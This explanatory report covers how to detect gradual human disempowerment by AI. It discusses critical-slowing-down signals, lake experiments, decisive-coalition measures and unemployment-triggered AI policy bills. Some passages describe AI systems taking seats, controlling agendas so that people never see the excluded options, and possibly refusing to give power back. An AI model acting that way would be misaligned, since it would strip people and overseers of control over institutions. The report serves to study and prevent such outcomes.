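# Early warning of gradual human disempowerment: leading signals and trigger levels

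## What gradual loss of human influence is, and what a warning must do

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over their functions. Researchers think this is one of several ways advanced AI could go badly for people. Unlike the better-known ones, it does not require a machine that deceives its makers or seizes power. Companies, ministries and households delegate, which here means that they hand an AI system a task or decision that people used to carry out. Each may have a good reason to delegate, but together their choices could cause a loss of influence that people cannot later undo. Preventing that depends in large part on someone noticing the loss while people can still reverse it.

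Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the scenario its name, and much later work starts from their account.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments broadly produce things that people want, but that nothing guarantees this. They see two mechanisms behind it. People steer institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people in order to function, which puts implicit pressure on them. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated enough to earn. An army needs soldiers who are willing to fight, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A company has to offer terms that somebody will accept. This pressure is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to run without it.

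AI systems that can do the work more cheaply weaken both mechanisms. Most people's spending comes from wages, so people whose labour is no longer needed also have less influence as customers. People may keep the right to vote even when the government no longer needs their taxes, military service or cooperation. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit compared this to oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for revenue. In culture, as AI systems write, select and recommend more of what people read and watch, human taste and authorship have less effect on which ideas spread.

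People can gradually lose influence even if nobody wants that to happen. CBS News illustrated the competitive pressure with an imaginary hammer maker whose owner would like to keep the workers. A competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers for less, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must replace the workers or close. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural shifts alter economic and political behaviour, so people who lost influence in the economy could not simply count on politics or culture to regain it.

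Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The argument assumes that AI systems become good enough and cheap enough to replace most of the human labour and thought on which institutions now run. If replacement stays partial, the loss of influence probably will too. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examined the related case in which AI systems take power, and concluded that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require them to gain power on an extreme scale. Bales called the case for expecting that speculative.

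### What "irreversible" means here

Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". Recovery would remain possible in principle, but people would lack the means to bring it about, because the usual ways of correcting an institution, such as voting it out, striking or refusing to buy, would have weakened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. A low level of human influence at some date therefore does not prove that the loss is permanent. Intact institutions do not prove that people still have real influence, because formal authority can outlast it. For example, a parliament might go on passing laws for years after its laws had stopped making much difference.

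The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain lost influence without unacceptable sacrifice. Nobody has located it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" past which normal institutions cannot rebuild lost capacity. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) derives critical thresholds from a formal model, but according to the paper, current evidence does not yet support them. Kulveit and colleagues say that research is needed to find such thresholds.

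### Terms for judging a warning

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of concern does, while a lagging indicator changes only once the outcome has begun or is complete. For a restaurant, next month's bookings are a leading indicator of income and last year's accounts are a lagging one. The two are easy to confuse, as in an example from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues' *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A political party polls well in a district, stops campaigning there, and then runs into a scandal. The party has treated a record of past opinion as a forecast. The same measure can also lag behind one outcome and lead another. For example, job losses among translators come after firms have decided to automate translation, but they might come before any change in how much attention translators get from a government.

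A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. A missed event is one that no warning preceded, such as a fire on a night when the detector's battery is flat. A more sensitive detector will usually miss fewer fires but give more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse. With slow social change, a successful warning may also look just like a false alarm in the record, because no event follows if people heed the warning and avert the loss.

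Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the response takes. If a car's fuel light comes on 50 kilometres before the tank runs dry, the driver can reach a petrol station 30 kilometres away but not one 80 kilometres away.

### The time condition

For a warning of gradual disempowerment to be useful, the following has to hold:

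**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time left before the point of no return**

Timing starts when the change first leaves a measurable trace. The detection stage includes establishing that the trace is more than noise. The decision stage ends when people with the authority to respond choose a response, and the action stage ends when that response takes effect, which may be long after a government announces it.

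Fire engineers use a condition of the same form. *Fire-safety engineering* (2009), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, states the basic principle that the time available for safe escape must exceed the time required by an adequate margin of safety. The time required is the sum of the times from ignition to detection, from detection to a general warning, from the warning to the first movement towards an exit, and from that movement to safety. People often do other things before they leave, and studies have found that this delay can be the largest part of the time required.

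Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, express the idea as the ratio of the reaction time to an alert, τ, to the intervention time left to avoid a bad outcome, T. If τ/T is greater than 1, they write, "we have lost control". Because τ starts at the alert, time spent on detection has already reduced T. For the climate, they feared that T might have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. They also thought that people might still influence how fast the damage accumulates after a tipping point, so a warning that comes too late to avoid the bad outcome may still be useful.

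To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose detection takes 18 months, decision 12 months and action 24 months, for a total of 54 months. Eighteen months is a reasonable time for detection, because a yearly survey whose results come out six months after the interviews can take that long to register a change that began just after the previous round. If the point of no return is five years away, the response takes effect with six months to spare. If it is three years away, only six months remain for the 24-month programme after the decision, so the response comes 18 months late.

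Better measurement alone is not enough in the three-year case, because deciding and acting would take all 36 months even if detection were instant.

| Invented case | Total time needed | With 5 years left | With 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages as above | 54 months | 6 months to spare | 18 months late |
| Instant detection | 36 months | 24 months to spare | No margin |
| Response agreed in advance | 42 months | 18 months to spare | 6 months late |
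| Instant detection and response agreed in advance | 24 months | 36 months to spare | 12 months to spare |

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) reached a similar conclusion about ecosystems in *Turning back from the brink*, which studied warning indicators for large, abrupt and long-lasting changes. Large increases in the indicators came only once a change was under way, often too late for managers to avert it. Biggs and colleagues suggested defining critical indicator levels instead of waiting to detect a change, and thought that success would also depend on policy processes that let society respond faster.

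A warning may go unused even when it leaves enough time to act. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and they cite two disasters in which the loop failed despite a sign of danger. In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, but it did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that a seal would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, launched anyway.

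### Why the point of no return can come early

The time left is probably the hardest term to estimate, and people are likely to overestimate it because they picture the point of no return at the end of the process, when they have little influence left. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) explain in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* why that point may come much sooner.

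They define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to it. In their example, organised crime takes over a city. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each success makes the next one easier because fewer people are able or willing to resist. Early on, the city could still get the problem under control, but later it cannot, even though it still has a mayor, courts and many honest officers.

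People can contain the problem only while the power they still have is at least as great as the power they would need. The first falls while the second grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society's capacity to respond starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year, while the capacity it needs starts at 20 and rises by 10 a year. The two are equal after four years, when both are 60. The society's capacity does not reach zero until year ten. An observer who planned to raise the alarm once half the capacity had gone would do so in year five, a year too late.

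*Disempowerment spirals* gives several examples of this pattern. A cult member becomes too isolated and dependent to leave, a business loses too many key employees to preserve a healthy culture, and a country at war loses too much industry to manufacture weapons. In each case, the actor still exists and has some power after crossing the threshold. The paper also notes that one process can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, the point at which nobody can limit the spread anymore comes well before the loss of key institutions.

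Spirals also affect the other side of the time condition, which is how long a response takes. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), coordination (getting people to act together) and implementation (carrying the response out). These correspond roughly to detecting, deciding and acting, so a threat that weakens these capacities also slows each stage. In the five-year example above, if all three stages took one ninth longer, the six-month margin would be gone. Delegation to AI systems could plausibly cause such a slowdown. Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who do not practise a skill lose it, and that there may then be nobody who can fix a system when something goes wrong.

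Much of this could happen unnoticed. Incomes may rise while people's share of influence falls, and officials may keep signing decisions they no longer understand well enough to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where human control might decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority.

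The essay on spirals offers a way to think about the problem, supported only by analogies. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks would take the form of a spiral, and they say that people usually cannot pinpoint when a threshold is crossed. They also say that outside help can rescue an actor who has passed it. A city can call in the national police, for example, but humanity as a whole has no outside help available.

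Proposals for early warning differ mainly in what to monitor. Some researchers look for statistical signs that a system is nearing a tipping point, a threshold past which its own feedback moves it into a different lasting state. Others would measure human influence directly and set trigger levels in advance, meaning indicator values at which a stated response is due. Another approach is to watch sentinel sectors, those that automate early, for signs of what may follow elsewhere. Critics of all these methods doubt that a warning would come early enough or that people would act on it, so they would put protections in place without waiting for one.

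## The case for statistical warnings before a tipping point

Nobody understands economies, governments and cultures well enough to calculate at what point the loss of human influence would become irreversible. Statistical warnings are attractive because they might not require that understanding. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. Researchers can often estimate the speed of recovery from a record of the system's fluctuations.

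In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that very different systems should show the same signals before a tipping point, because the signals depend much more on how a stable state disappears than on what the system is made of. Arani, Carpenter and colleagues give examples as varied as a market crash, a rainforest turning into savanna and a person becoming trapped in depression. If human influence over institutions could collapse in a similar way, analysts might see the danger in employment or spending figures before anyone had a good theory of how AI changes society.

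### Two stable states and a fold

A system with a tipping point is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The ball's position is the state of the system, and after a small push the ball rolls back to the floor of its valley. As outside conditions slowly change, the valley becomes shallower and its floor moves closer to the ridge. Eventually the floor and the ridge meet, the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the other valley. Mathematicians call this meeting point a fold bifurcation.

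Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, simulated a lake that behaves like this. Phosphorus washes into the water from the surrounding land, and some of it settles in the sediment. Once the water is rich in phosphorus, the sediment releases much more of it, which keeps the water rich and feeds algae. In the model, a clear lake stays clear until the input passes about 1.0 gram per square metre a year. Once the lake has turned murky, it stays murky until the input falls below about 0.52 grams. The gap between the two thresholds is an example of hysteresis, which means that reversing a change takes more than restoring the conditions under which it happened.

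A single equation is enough to produce the same behaviour. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use this one:

**dx/dt = x − x³ + φ**

Here x is the state of the system and φ is the outside conditions. When φ is 0, the valley floors are at x = 1 and x = −1, with a ridge between them at x = 0. Suppose the system starts in the valley at x = 1 and φ slowly falls. At φ = −0.385 that valley disappears, and the system drops to about x = −1.15. It returns to the upper valley only if φ rises to +0.385.

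The recovery rate, a, measures how quickly the system returns to the valley floor after a small push. In this equation, a = 3x² − 1, where x is the system's position at the valley floor.

| Outside conditions (φ) | Valley floor (x) | Recovery rate (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| −0.385 (the fold) | 0.58 | 0 |

A plot of dx/dt against x shows why the recovery rate falls to zero. The curve crosses zero at the valley floor, where it slopes downwards, and again at the ridge, where it slopes upwards. The recovery rate is the steepness of the curve at the valley floor. When the floor and the ridge meet, the two crossings merge into a single point where the curve touches zero without crossing it. A smooth curve is flat at such a point, so the recovery rate there is zero.

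Much of the slowing in a system's recovery from disturbances comes late in its approach to a tipping point. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) note in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that close to a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. The rate therefore halves only after the system has covered three quarters of that distance. If conditions change steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, which forecasters can extend to zero to estimate when the system will tip.

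### Deriving the two standard signals

Researchers rarely know the equation for a real system, so they need signs of a falling recovery rate that they can find in data. They start by looking only at small deviations from the valley floor. The restoring force is then roughly proportional to the deviation, which gives a much simpler equation:

**dy = −a·y dt + s·dW**

Here y is the deviation and a is again the recovery rate. The last term represents random disturbances, such as the effect of weather on a lake. At each instant, dW is a new random push that averages zero, and s sets the strength of the pushes.

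Without the pushes, the deviation would shrink steadily, and after an interval Δt a fraction exp(−a·Δt) of it would remain. Pushes that arrive during the interval are unrelated to where the system was at the start, so they add scatter without making the two values more alike. The correlation between one observation and the next is therefore:

**autocorrelation = exp(−a·Δt)**

The variance, V, is the average squared deviation. Recovery removes variance at a rate of 2aV, while the random pushes add s² per unit of time. The variance settles where the two are equal:

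**variance = s²/(2a)**

Suppose the recovery rate, a, falls from 1.0 to 0.1 per month. The time the system takes to get halfway back from a push rises from about three weeks to about seven months. The autocorrelation of monthly data rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. An analyst with only the monthly data could infer a recovery rate of about 0.1 from the autocorrelation of 0.90.

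Analysts usually look for both signals because each can mislead. If the disturbances became twice as strong, the variance would quadruple even though the system was no closer to tipping. The autocorrelation would not change, since s does not appear in its formula, but it does depend on how often analysts measure the system. With yearly data, the same fall in the recovery rate would raise the autocorrelation from almost zero to only 0.30.

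### How researchers look for them

The usual first step is to remove any long-term trend and regular cycles from the data. Neighbouring values in a steadily rising series resemble each other whether or not recovery has slowed, so a trend left in the data would look like a warning.

The analyst then calculates the autocorrelation and variance within a window of fixed length, moves the window forward one step and repeats the calculation, producing a series that tracks each signal over time. As Du Plessis and colleagues explain, the window must be long enough to capture how the system behaves but short enough to leave a useful number of results. With ten years of monthly data and a five-year window, the analyst gets 61 values of each signal, but the windows overlap so much that only the first and last share no data.

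The last step is to test whether the signal has risen. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every value is higher than all those before it and −1 if every value is lower. A high τ can arise for reasons unrelated to a tipping point, so researchers generate many artificial series that share selected properties of the real one but have no tipping point ahead. If the artificial series often produce a τ as high as the real series does, the warning is weak. Du Plessis and colleagues caution that the result depends on how researchers build the artificial series.

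### Laboratory tests

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested the theory on cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes. Too much light harms them, and the population collapses above a critical light level. The researchers disturbed the population slightly under different conditions and found that it recovered more slowly the closer it was to the critical level. Autocorrelation in its natural fluctuations also rose. A follow-up, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, confirmed that light-stressed cyanobacteria can have two stable states, and that the population recovers along a different path from the one that led to collapse.

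Budding yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) gave similar results. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* describes experiments that first located the threshold at which yeast populations collapse, so that the signals could be checked against it. Fluctuations became larger and lasted longer near the threshold.

These experiments are good evidence that critical slowing down happens in living things, but weaker evidence that it can be used to predict when a collapse will happen. Veraart and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations prevent anyone from predicting the timing, and suggested using the signals to rank systems broadly from resilient to fragile. For gradual disempowerment, such a ranking might help a government decide which institutions to examine first, but the government could not use it to work out how many years it had left.

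### Whole-lake experiments

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) moved the test from the laboratory to a lake dominated by small, plankton-eating fish. The lake already had 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat such fish, and the team gradually added more, 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass then produced nearly 1,300 young. The small fish declined, larger plankton became more common and the amount of algae began to swing up and down. For comparison, the team used a neighbouring lake that was already dominated by bass and had the same weather but no intervention.

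The team measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, and calculated each day's signals from the previous 28 days of readings. In the summer of 2009 the variance was at times much higher in the altered lake than in the reference lake, and the recovery rate was close to zero for several weeks. The food webs of the two lakes did not become similar until about August 2010, more than a year later.

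The signals appeared even though Carpenter and colleagues did not know the precise mechanism of the transition, which supports the central claim of this approach. But they planned the study using earlier experiments and a model of the lake, and they chose chlorophyll because they knew it responds strongly to changes in the food web. An analyst of a less familiar system might well monitor the wrong variable.

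Carpenter and colleagues counted the lead time to the end of the transition. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change at that point.

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports an experiment led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia. The researchers gradually enriched one lake with nutrients, enriched a second continuously and left a third alone. Before they began, they set the values of the warning signals at which they would stop enriching the first lake.

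Batt and colleagues report that the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to that lake, Peter Lake in Michigan, every day from 1 June 2015 and stopped on 29 June, after the warnings. According to the University of Virginia's *Scientists develop early warning system toxic algae blooms*, the algae soon declined to roughly the level in the lake that had received no nutrients, while a large bloom formed in the lake that kept receiving them. Carpenter told PBS Wisconsin, in *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*, that the method gave two to about six weeks' notice, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

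This is probably the best single piece of evidence for statistical warnings. A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm, but the third lake gives a good indication of what would have happened without a response. But the response was unusually easy, because the researchers controlled the source of the nutrients, had already agreed when to stop, and could stop in a day. A government trying to slow the delegation of work to AI systems would have none of these advantages unless it had arranged them in advance.

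The lead time varied widely when researchers repeated the test. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* covers six nutrient additions, five of which caused blooms. At least one signal preceded the peak in chlorophyll every time, but the warnings came 1 to 57 days before a bloom, and a lake manager could do almost nothing with one day's notice. An earlier account of the same experiments, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), also reported more signals before larger blooms, which is encouraging if large events matter most.

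### Claims about human societies

Researchers have since applied the method far beyond lakes, including to ocean currents. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024) and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of case studies. This finding warrants some caution because researchers may be less likely to publish failures, and a study of a known collapse cannot show how often the same signals rise when no collapse follows.

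Two archaeological studies come closest to the loss of human influence, because they concern whole societies. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) estimated population size from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Populations in Neolithic Europe grew after farming arrived and later collapsed. In seven of nine regional datasets, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Dating errors could distort such a record, but the researchers ran simulations and judged that these errors were unlikely to explain the pattern.

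In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used finer data, yearly records of building activity in what is now the south-western United States. They found signs of critical slowing down before several dramatic transformations of Pueblo societies there. The researchers concluded that slow internal changes had left the societies fragile, so a shock such as a drought was more likely to trigger a transformation.

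Both studies make it more plausible that societies can show critical slowing down, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could use it as a warning. The researchers looked back at upheavals they already knew about, using records that run for centuries. Nobody at the time was calculating autocorrelations or deciding how to respond to them.

### Four conditions

Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions that the standard method needs:

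1. The system tips because it passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable state loses its stability.
2. The random disturbances are simple in form and small enough for the linear equation to hold until the system is close to tipping.
3. There are enough good data, at short enough intervals, to estimate the recovery rate.
4. The system is close enough to the bifurcation for a simple standard equation to describe it, and outside conditions change slowly and in a consistent direction.

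If any of these conditions fails, the method can miss an event or give a false alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets them. The bass experiment was designed to come close to meeting them. Carpenter and colleagues changed the lake slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, took readings every few minutes and had a reference lake. They described this setup as ideal for detecting a warning.

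The fourth condition matters most for predicting when a system will tip. Extending a trend in the recovery rate assumes the trend will continue, but outside conditions may reverse or suddenly start changing faster. A small tipping event may also come before the large one and change the trend. For these reasons, Du Plessis and colleagues favour forecasts with a time limit, such as whether a system will tip within 20 years. A forecast that it will tip at some unspecified time cannot be proved wrong.

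### Three ways to tip

The first condition excludes some tipping events altogether. Fang and colleagues use one simple model of the Earth's temperature to illustrate three different causes.

In the **bifurcation** case, incoming sunlight is slowly reduced until the current stable temperature no longer exists. In the ball analogy, the valley gradually flattens and disappears. Researchers developed critical slowing down as a warning signal for this case.

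Even when conditions stay constant, random disturbances can eventually push a system into another stable state. The system's underlying stability has not changed, so its recovery from disturbances may not slow detectably beforehand, and Dakos and colleagues expect such events to be largely unpredictable. In practice, random disturbances and changing conditions often combine. As the system becomes less stable, a smaller disturbance is enough to tip it, so its recovery may slow somewhat and it may still tip well before the bifurcation.

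The speed of change alone can cause tipping. In the model, conditions change in a way that moves the stable state but never removes it. If the change is slow, the temperature keeps up with the stable state. Above a critical speed, it falls behind and the system tips. The margin can be narrow. The critical value of the parameter that sets the speed is about 0.175, and the system follows its stable state at 0.16 but tips at 0.18.

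Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a system may cross a threshold and still recover if conditions return quickly enough. Analysts cannot tell from past fluctuations whether it will recover, because that depends on what happens next. Dakos and colleagues think that tipping caused by rapid change might give some warning, but Du Plessis and colleagues say that forecasting under rapid change generally requires knowing future conditions as well as the current state and trend. If companies and governments adopt AI quickly, analysts may therefore need a working model of the institutions involved and a forecast of adoption before they can interpret the statistics.

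## The case for measured indicators with preset trigger levels

A government might manage without such a model if it measured human influence directly and decided in advance what to do when the measure reached a certain value. It would not need to know where a tipping point was, or even whether one existed. It could also detect losses that critical slowing down can miss, such as those from rapid change or steady decline.

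Deciding on the response early saves time, as in the invented 54-month example, and may also protect the decision from pressure. At the outset, few people know what they would lose from the response. By the time an indicator reaches its trigger level, companies that profit from delegation may have gained political influence while most voters have lost it, and somebody can always argue that the latest figure is a blip. A preset rule does not prevent that argument, but it means that those who want to wait have to justify the delay.

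An agreed trigger level might also help people act together. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people are likely to cooperate less when they are uncertain where a threshold lies. A trigger level would give them a common signal to act, although it would not show where the point of no return is.

### What to measure

Rising incomes can hide a loss of influence, so Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures than the usual economic statistics, covering the economy, culture and politics.

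The first proposed economic indicator is labour's share of GDP. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. The other proposed economic indicators are AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The proposed cultural indicators are how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems have become.

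"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes political measures that include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces. It also proposes examining how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Because a loss in one area can spread to another, it suggests tracking the use of AI in activities such as lobbying that turn economic power into political power.

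Some indicators would be much harder to measure than others. Statisticians already estimate labour's share of GDP, but there is no standard way to count corporate decisions or tell who made them. A manager who accepts an AI system's ranking of five suppliers may have thought carefully about the ranking or merely signed it. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful support from loss of influence as an open research question, and they propose no trigger levels.

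### Measuring who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) offers a measure that could apply to many kinds of institution. Its model uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026).

The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. Such a coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

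Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Adding the groups of four and five gives 16 decisive coalitions in all. Power is evenly spread, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. Each minimal coalition has three members, all human.

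In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, where fewer people have a role in the decision. If the committee automates some of its work and cuts two of its five seats, the minimal coalition, or smallest group that can settle a matter, falls from three people to two.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. Suppose they take over two of the five seats, with one vote each. Only one of the ten possible three-member majorities then consists entirely of people, so the three people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree. A single person with the support of both AI systems can outvote the other two people. If AI systems took a third seat, people could no longer decide anything on their own.

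An AI system that controls the agenda can limit people's choices even when people cast every vote. Suppose five people award a grant by majority vote, but an AI system chooses which three of 20 applications they see. Any three members can still choose among those three applications, but even all five together cannot fund one of the other 17. An observer who counted only votes would find no change. To detect the loss, the observer would have to treat the choice among all 20 applications as the decision. No coalition could then secure the grant for a particular applicant without the AI system. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle route, because people would not know about the options that the system had excluded.

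The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. In the committee, this could be one AI system whose vote settles every matter. An observer would still have to check who was in the coalition, because five committee members who must all agree also form a single minimal coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a decision-making process is from the end state. That measure could be falsely reassuring, since people may pass the point of no return long before the end state. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss could be permanent: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. A lack of skills or money could prevent a recovery even while people still held most of the votes.

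Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. If every deciding majority on the committee had to include at least two people, the committee could give one seat to an AI system but not two.

Such a rule is easy to check, but two members who approve whatever an AI system recommends would satisfy it as well as two who examine every case. It would help to track, as Boudreaux suggests, how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks fall under one system's authority. The override rate may fall because the system has improved or because people have stopped checking. Auditors could probably tell which by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. RAND is developing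 what Boudreaux calls "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

### Proposals for AI policy

Politicians in the United States have begun to propose trigger levels for AI policy, mostly based on unemployment. In August 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which the House referred to committees. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models process. The rates would rise as unemployment increased above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

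The table compares this bill with three others. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Brian Schatz, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* covers a bill by Senator Ron Wyden. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would change unemployment insurance (UI) in general.

| Proposal | Unemployment trigger | Response |
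|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Above 5% | Higher tax on AI companies to pay for jobs |
| Schatz's planned bill | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Regulators and public funding programmes give priority to effects on employment |
| Wyden's bill | 8.5% | Unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, double the usual maximum |
| UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act | Three-month average at least 0.5 percentage points above its recent low | Extended unemployment benefits |

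Other proposals call for automatic triggers but don't specify their levels. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeds "defined thresholds", but doesn't set those thresholds. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the New York politician Alex Bores proposes direct payments that would start automatically on "clear economic triggers".

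None of these proposals would directly limit what companies may delegate to AI systems, and unemployment is a poor measure of human influence. According to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, experts told a Senate subcommittee that the biggest change might be in people's tasks at work, not mass unemployment. If so, people could lose most of their say in decisions but keep their jobs, without unemployment reaching any of these levels.

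Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. AEI's *Democrats' Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration's "Strongest Economy" Claims* (2024) pointed out that several bills with automatic triggers would have required immediate stimulus payments when unemployment reached 4.3% in July 2024. In the Semafor debate, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute cited the same rate as a reason to think that AI had not yet caused mass job losses. Whether a rate counts as alarming depends on whether the rule uses a fixed level or a rise from a recent low.

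Even an accurate trigger can set off an unsuitable response. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that US unemployment insurance exists to replace lost income temporarily and to steady the economy in a downturn. It was not designed for a lasting change in the kinds of work available.

Better data would allow triggers that are more specific to AI. The Office of Sen. Warner (2025) describes a bill under which major companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs and other job effects every quarter. A government could respond to these figures without waiting for total unemployment to rise, though it would depend on employers to report honestly which layoffs AI had caused.

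### Choosing the level

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. For each possible trigger level, it plots the share of events that the indicator detects against the share of quiet periods in which the indicator gives a false alarm. A perfect indicator's curve passes through the corner of the graph where detection is 100% and false alarms are zero. A useless indicator's curve is a diagonal line, because the indicator gives a warning just as often when no event is coming as when one is.

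The following table shows three points on the curve of an invented indicator, for an event with a 2% chance of happening each year.

| Trigger level | Events detected | False alarms in quiet years | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 31% | 6% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| High | 55% | 2% | 36% |

The figures in the last column are low because quiet years are much more common than years with an event. In 1,000 years at the middle trigger level, for example, the event would come in 20, and the indicator would give a warning in 16 of those. It would also give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 16 of the 114 warnings, or 14%, would be right.

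Du Plessis and colleagues describe one way to choose a level, which is to take the point on the curve closest to the perfect corner. Here that is the middle level. But this method treats a 10% false alarm rate as equally bad as a 10% missed event rate, and in most real decisions one of these errors does far more harm than the other. Du Plessis and colleagues note that analysts can also weight the errors by the harm they do.

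Suppose that acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event was coming. If p is the probability of the event, not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

**p > C/L**

L is only the part of the loss that the response would avoid. If the response works half the time, L is half as large and the required probability doubles.

If a response costs $5 billion and would avoid a loss of $100 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 5%. A warning that is right 14% of the time easily meets that standard. Over the 1,000 years, 114 responses would cost $570 billion and avoid losses of $1,600 billion, even though 98 of the responses were unnecessary. If each response cost $20 billion, the total would be $2,280 billion, and the government would do better to ignore the warnings. But it could switch to the high trigger level, where 36% of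 warnings are right, and responding would again save more than it cost.

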